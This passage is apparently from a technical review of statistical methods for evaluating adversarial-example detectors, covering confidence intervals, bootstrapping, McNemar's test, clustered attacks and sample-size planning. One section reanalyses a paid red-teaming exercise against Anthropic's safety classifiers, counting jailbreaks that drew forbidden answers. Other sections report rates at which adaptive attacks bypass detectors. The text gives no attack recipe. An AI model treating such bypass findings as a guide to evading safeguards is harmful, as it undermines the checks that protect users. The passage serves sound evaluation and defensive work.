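If a detector makes no errors on n test examples, the one-sided 95% upper limit U on its error rate solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives U ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and in general it is −ln α, where α is the accepted chance that the limit falls below the true error rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula for small medical studies that lets the user choose the confidence level.

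The table applies these methods to four of VoteAlign's results. The two-sided intervals are Clopper–Pearson.

| Result | Measured rate | One-sided 95% limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 false alarms in 100,000 ImageNet photographs | FPR 0.027% | at most 0.0372% | 0.018% to 0.039% |
| 1 miss in 3,066 PGD-40 attacks on ImageNet | TPR 99.97% | at least 99.85% | 99.82% to 99.999% |
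| No false alarms in 2,000 satellite images | FPR 0% | at most 0.15% | 0% to 0.18% |
| 100 of 100 attacks on photographs of textures caught | TPR 100% | at least 97% | 96.4% to 100% |

The detection rates on the texture photographs are all whole percentages, which implies 100 attacks. The 100% in the last row is weaker evidence of a high TPR than the 99.97% in the second row, because it comes from so few attacks.

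When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. For a detector, thoroughness means the strength of the attacks used to test it.

### When the threshold is uncertain too

Binomial intervals for the FPR and TPR are enough if the designers fixed the threshold before the test, as Wan and Yang did. The results then describe one detector at one setting. But many papers report "TPR at 5% FPR", with the threshold set on a sample. That threshold can miss the target FPR, as described earlier, which changes the TPR too.

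*pROC*, which introduces a software package for ROC curves, gives a medical example. At a fixed threshold on a clinical score, the 95% intervals were 26.0% to 54.0% for the TPR and 1.1% to 11.0% for the FPR. With the FPR held at 10% instead, the interval for the TPR was 32.8% to 68.8%, so the two TPR intervals are not interchangeable.

The bootstrap can account for both sources of error.

1. Draw ordinary images at random from the ones that set the threshold, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Apply the threshold rule to this new set.
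2. Draw attacks in the same way, and compute the TPR at the new threshold.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval.

The *pROC* paper advises that 10,000 repetitions settle the second significant digit fairly well, while 2,000 settle only the first.

Error in setting the threshold could add more uncertainty to the verifier's TPR than the limited number of attacks does. In a single run, 1,000 attacks give the TPR a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, or an interval of ±3 points. If the threshold was set on the 2,000 ordinary test images, the true FPR has a standard error of about half a point. Between an FPR of 1% and 5%, the verifier's TPR rises by about 4.3 points for each point of FPR, so the threshold adds a standard error of roughly 2 points to the TPR. Combining the two errors widens the interval to about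 ±5 points.

At very low FPRs the bootstrap becomes unreliable, because two or three images determine the threshold. Tong and colleagues instead use exact binomial limits. They take each calibration score in turn as a possible threshold and compute an upper limit on its FPR. From a separate set of attacks, they compute lower and upper limits on its TPR. At each threshold, the limits all hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% for δ = 5%. Plotting them for every threshold gives a band in place of the usual ROC curve. One detector is convincingly better at a given FPR limit if the bottom of its band is above the top of the other's. When Tong and colleagues compared two methods on 498 tumour samples, the bands overlapped at every limit, so neither was convincingly better.

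### Intervals for an AUC

The AUC compares every attack with every ordinary image. With 1,000 attacks and 2,000 ordinary images, that makes two million comparisons. They aren't independent, because each attack takes part in 2,000 of them. Treating them as independent would give the verifier's AUC of 79.1% an interval of about ±0.06 points, but the correct interval for a single run could be as wide as ±2.5 points.

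DeLong's method avoids this mistake. For each attack, compute the share of ordinary inputs that score lower. For each ordinary input, compute the share of attacks that score higher. Then

SE² = (variance of the attacks' shares)/m + (variance of the ordinary inputs' shares)/n

where m is the number of attacks, n is the number of ordinary inputs and SE is the standard error of the AUC. The 95% interval is the AUC ± 1.96 · SE. The method extends to the difference between two detectors tested on the same inputs.

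The bootstrap also works if it resamples inputs rather than comparisons. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) scores AI systems that review scientific papers on whether they can tell better papers from worse ones. It resamples papers because the same paper appears in many comparisons.

Both methods fail if every attack scores higher than every ordinary input. The AUC is then 100% in every resample, and the interval has no width.

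### Two detectors on the same attacks

When two detectors face the same attacks, the ones that both catch or both miss don't help to rank them. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of attacks that only the first detector caught and c the number that only the second caught. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss, so the p-value is twice the probability of min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses. The 95% interval for the difference in TPR is

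(b − c)/n ± (1.96/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 attacks, and the first catches 900 while the second catches 880. If they disagree on 40 attacks, with the first catching 30 of those and the second catching the other 10, the p-value is 0.2% and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates is 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would get a p-value of 15% and might conclude that the detectors were equally good.

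Wan and Yang report that, on the same 100,000 ordinary images, VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms and TTP raised 89. These totals don't show how many images set off both detectors, but the comparison is least conclusive if none did. Even then, the p-value is below one in ten million, and VoteAlign raises between 41 and 83 fewer false alarms per 100,000 images.

The evidence from texture photographs is much weaker. VoteAlign caught all 100 attacks and TTP caught 95, so they disagreed on five attacks, all caught only by VoteAlign, which gives a p-value of 6%. With thresholds recalibrated on that collection, VoteAlign also raised five false alarms to TTP's two. The p-value for that difference is between 25% and 45%, depending on how many false alarms the two detectors shared.

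Adaptive attacks complicate the pairing because each detector faces images built to evade it. The tester can still pair results by source photograph, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did when they compared two versions of their verifier on a second type of network, using the same photographs and the same wrong target classes. For each photograph, the tester should record whether the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. Keeping only the attacks that fooled the classifier could leave the two detectors with different sets of photographs.

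### Several attacks from one photograph

Testers often build several attacks from one photograph, such as one for each wrong class. These attacks aren't independent, because a detector that catches one will probably catch the others. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* covers the same problem in medical research, where results from a patient's two eyes are correlated.

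With m attacks per photograph and a correlation of ρ between the results for one photograph, n attacks are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100 photographs with ten attacks each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 attacks are worth about 180, so the interval for a TPR of 90% is ±4.4 points instead of ±1.9.

A tester doesn't need to know the correlation. In the bootstrap, it is enough to draw source photographs and take all the attacks that belong to each one. Miller gives a formula that does the same job:

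SE = (1/n) · √(Σ over photographs of (Σ over attacks of (s − s̄))²)

Here s is 1 for a caught attack and 0 for a missed one, and s̄ is the TPR. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The formula is reliable only with a fair number of clusters, which here are photographs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it were too narrow when there were few clusters.

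If a tester can't correct a confidence interval for correlation between related examples, it helps to say so. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, a study of eye images from premature infants, gives Wilson intervals and states that they don't account for the correlation between images of the same infant.

### Spread across training runs

Training a network involves random choices, so the same design gives a somewhat different detector each time. Over three runs, the verifier's TPR at 5% FPR had a mean of 38.8% and a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With so few runs, the interval for the mean has to use the t distribution:

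38.8 ± 4.30 · 5.6/√3

This gives about 25% to 53%. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 3 to 35 percentage points.

The interval of ±3 points from 1,000 attacks applies to one particular trained verifier, while the range from 25% to 53% applies to the average verifier that this training procedure would produce. An owner who has trained a verifier should test it and use the first kind of interval, widened for the threshold if necessary. An owner who has only read the paper needs a wider range than the second, because a single new run varies more than the average does. The 95% range for the next run is about 11% to 67%.

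A small spread across runs can also make a rate look more certain than it is. When Wan and Yang used only the third of VoteAlign's three scoring heads with the SVM, each of five training runs gave exactly eight false alarms in 100,000 images, which they reported as 8.0 ± 0.0. The runs shared one SVM and one set of test images. The confidence interval for eight false alarms in 100,000 is still 0.003% to 0.016%, and another 100,000 images could easily produce four alarms or twelve.

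Comparisons between designs also need confidence intervals. The verifier's AUC was 4.1 points higher without its "signatures", but with three runs of each version, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −1 to 9 points. On the house-number photographs, the AUC was also higher without signatures, so removing them probably does raise the AUC, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Comparing runs with matching random seeds might narrow the interval.

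### Thirteen failures against two

When failures are rare, even hundreds of thousands of trials may be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's text classifiers. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The earliest system had 13 in 695,000 queries, and its replacement had 2 in 226,000.

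The second rate is less than half the first, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the replacement as more robust. An exact test starts from the 15 vulnerabilities and asks how they would fall between the systems by chance. The replacement received 24.5% of the queries. If the systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the replacement, and the probability of two or fewer out of 15 would be

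0.755¹⁵ + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755¹⁴ + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the replacement's favour would still arise about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.05 to 2.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a twentyfold improvement to a doubling of vulnerability.

Here are all four systems. The intervals are exact, and each p-value is one-sided and compares that system with the first.

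| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | – |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 0.25 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0.11 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.15 |

All three newer systems have lower rates than the first, which is mildly encouraging. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing that pooled rate with the first system's gives a p-value of about 0.045, but nobody planned that comparison in advance.

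These calculations also assume that queries are independent trials, which they are not. One person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, and someone who has found one vulnerability is more likely to find another. The true intervals are therefore probably wider. A better analysis would resample people rather than individual queries, as one would resample source photographs.

The conditions differed too. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second protected Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. To leave out people who weren't really attacking, they counted queries only from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so the number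 of queries counted depends partly on how readily each system refuses.

Discovery times are based on even fewer observations. The 27-hour average for the first system comes from four attacks that got it to answer all eight questions, and the 100-hour figure for the second comes from one such attack.

### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence interval for a detection rate applies only to the kind of attack tested. The interval for TTP's true positive rate against PGD-40 is 94.8% to 96.2%, but its rate against APGD-DLR was only 59.1%. Testing more PGD-40 images would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to 59.1%.

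Choosing the best of many results can inflate a detection rate, just as it can invalidate a limit on false alarms. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true detection rate of 90%, and a designer tests each on its own set of 1,000 attacks. The best score will average about 91.8% by luck alone, and the ordinary 95% interval around it will miss the true 90% far more often than one time in 20. The designer can use the same remedies as for false alarms, either testing the chosen version on fresh inputs or dividing the interval's 5% error rate by the number of versions.

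The same problem arises when someone uses the test results to pick a threshold. Wan and Yang report that VoteAlign could reach a TPR of 99.93% with an FPR of at most 0.02%. They found that setting by scanning the test images, so 0.02% isn't an upper bound on the FPR for other images. Even if they had fixed the setting beforehand, 20 false alarms in 100,000 would only show that the FPR was at most 0.029%.

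### How many inputs to test

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.1% requires testing 3,000 ordinary images with no false alarms. This is risky because a good detector may well raise a false alarm and fail the test. The table shows the chance of passing for two detectors that meet the limit.

| Ordinary images | Most false alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance if it is 0.025% |
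|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 7,760 | 3 | 46% | 87% |
| 19,450 | 12 | 82% | over 99% |

The designer has to choose the number of images beforehand. Adding images until the detector passes would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

Estimating a TPR near p to within ±w at 95% confidence takes about 3.84 · p(1 − p)/w² successful attacks. For a TPR of 90%, that is about 860 attacks for ±2 percentage points and 3,460 for ±1. Some attacks will fail, so the tester should start with more photographs than that.

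Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two systems on the same questions. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of d at the 5% level, the number of shared attacks is roughly

n = 7.85 · (D − d²)/d²

where D is the share of attacks on which the two detectors disagree. In the earlier example, with a difference of 2 points and disagreement on 4% of attacks, this comes to about 780. With separate attacks for each detector, it would take about 3,840 for each.

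If the verifier's standard deviation is 5.6 points, ten training runs would estimate its mean TPR to within about ±4 points, and 16 runs to within ±3. Red-teaming is harder to scale up. Showing that a new system has half the vulnerability rate of the old one would require finding about 70 vulnerabilities across both. At the old system's rate, this would take roughly 2.4 million queries per system, even if every query were independent.

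### A checklist and a model table

A reader can check a detector's results if the paper gives the following.

- **Counts.** Give the numbers behind each percentage, including how many attacks were attempted and how many fooled the classifier.
- **The kind of interval.** Say which method produced it and whether it is one-sided. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) sets out its conventions in one paragraph, with Wilson intervals for rates, t intervals for means and the bootstrap for percentiles.
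- **The meaning of "±".** In the verifier paper it is a standard deviation. Someone who took 38.8 ± 5.6 for a 95% interval would think the range was 33% to 44%.
- **The threshold.** State the rule, the number of images that set it and whether anyone changed it after seeing test results.
- **Independent units.** Give the number of source photographs, or of people in a red-teaming exercise.
- **Training runs.** Report their number and spread separately from the sampling error, and say what stayed the same between runs.
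- **Each attack by itself.** State its budget, its number of steps and whether it tried to evade the detector. Add the result for an attacker who uses whichever attack works best on each image.
- **Disagreements.** For two detectors on the same inputs, give b and c.
- **Everything that was tried.** Include the number of versions and thresholds compared, and name the obvious attacks that nobody ran.

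Publishing the score of every test input would let readers calculate most of these figures themselves.

The table gives the verifier's CIFAR-10 results in this form. They come from three training runs of a ResNet-18, each tested on 2,000 ordinary images and on 1,000 successful attacks of each kind. The attacks reached their chosen wrong class at least 96.4% of the time. The intervals are two-sided 95% t intervals for the average over training runs. The FPR and bypass rates use the verifier's own class thresholds.

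| Measure | Attack | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | None | 5.6% | 0.8 points | 3.6% to 7.5% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | Adaptive PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 21.5% | 2.7 points | 15% to 28% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | Adaptive PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38.8% | 5.6 points | 25% to 53% |
| Bypass rate | Adaptive PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 3.0 points | 50% to 65% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | Adaptive Carlini–Wagner style, ℓ2 3.0 | 2.7% | 0.4 points | 1.7% to 3.8% |
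| Bypass rate | Adaptive Carlini–Wagner style, ℓ2 3.0 | 95.6% | 1.2 points | 93% to 99% |
| Bypass rate | Best of all nine wrong classes for each image | Not tested | – | – |
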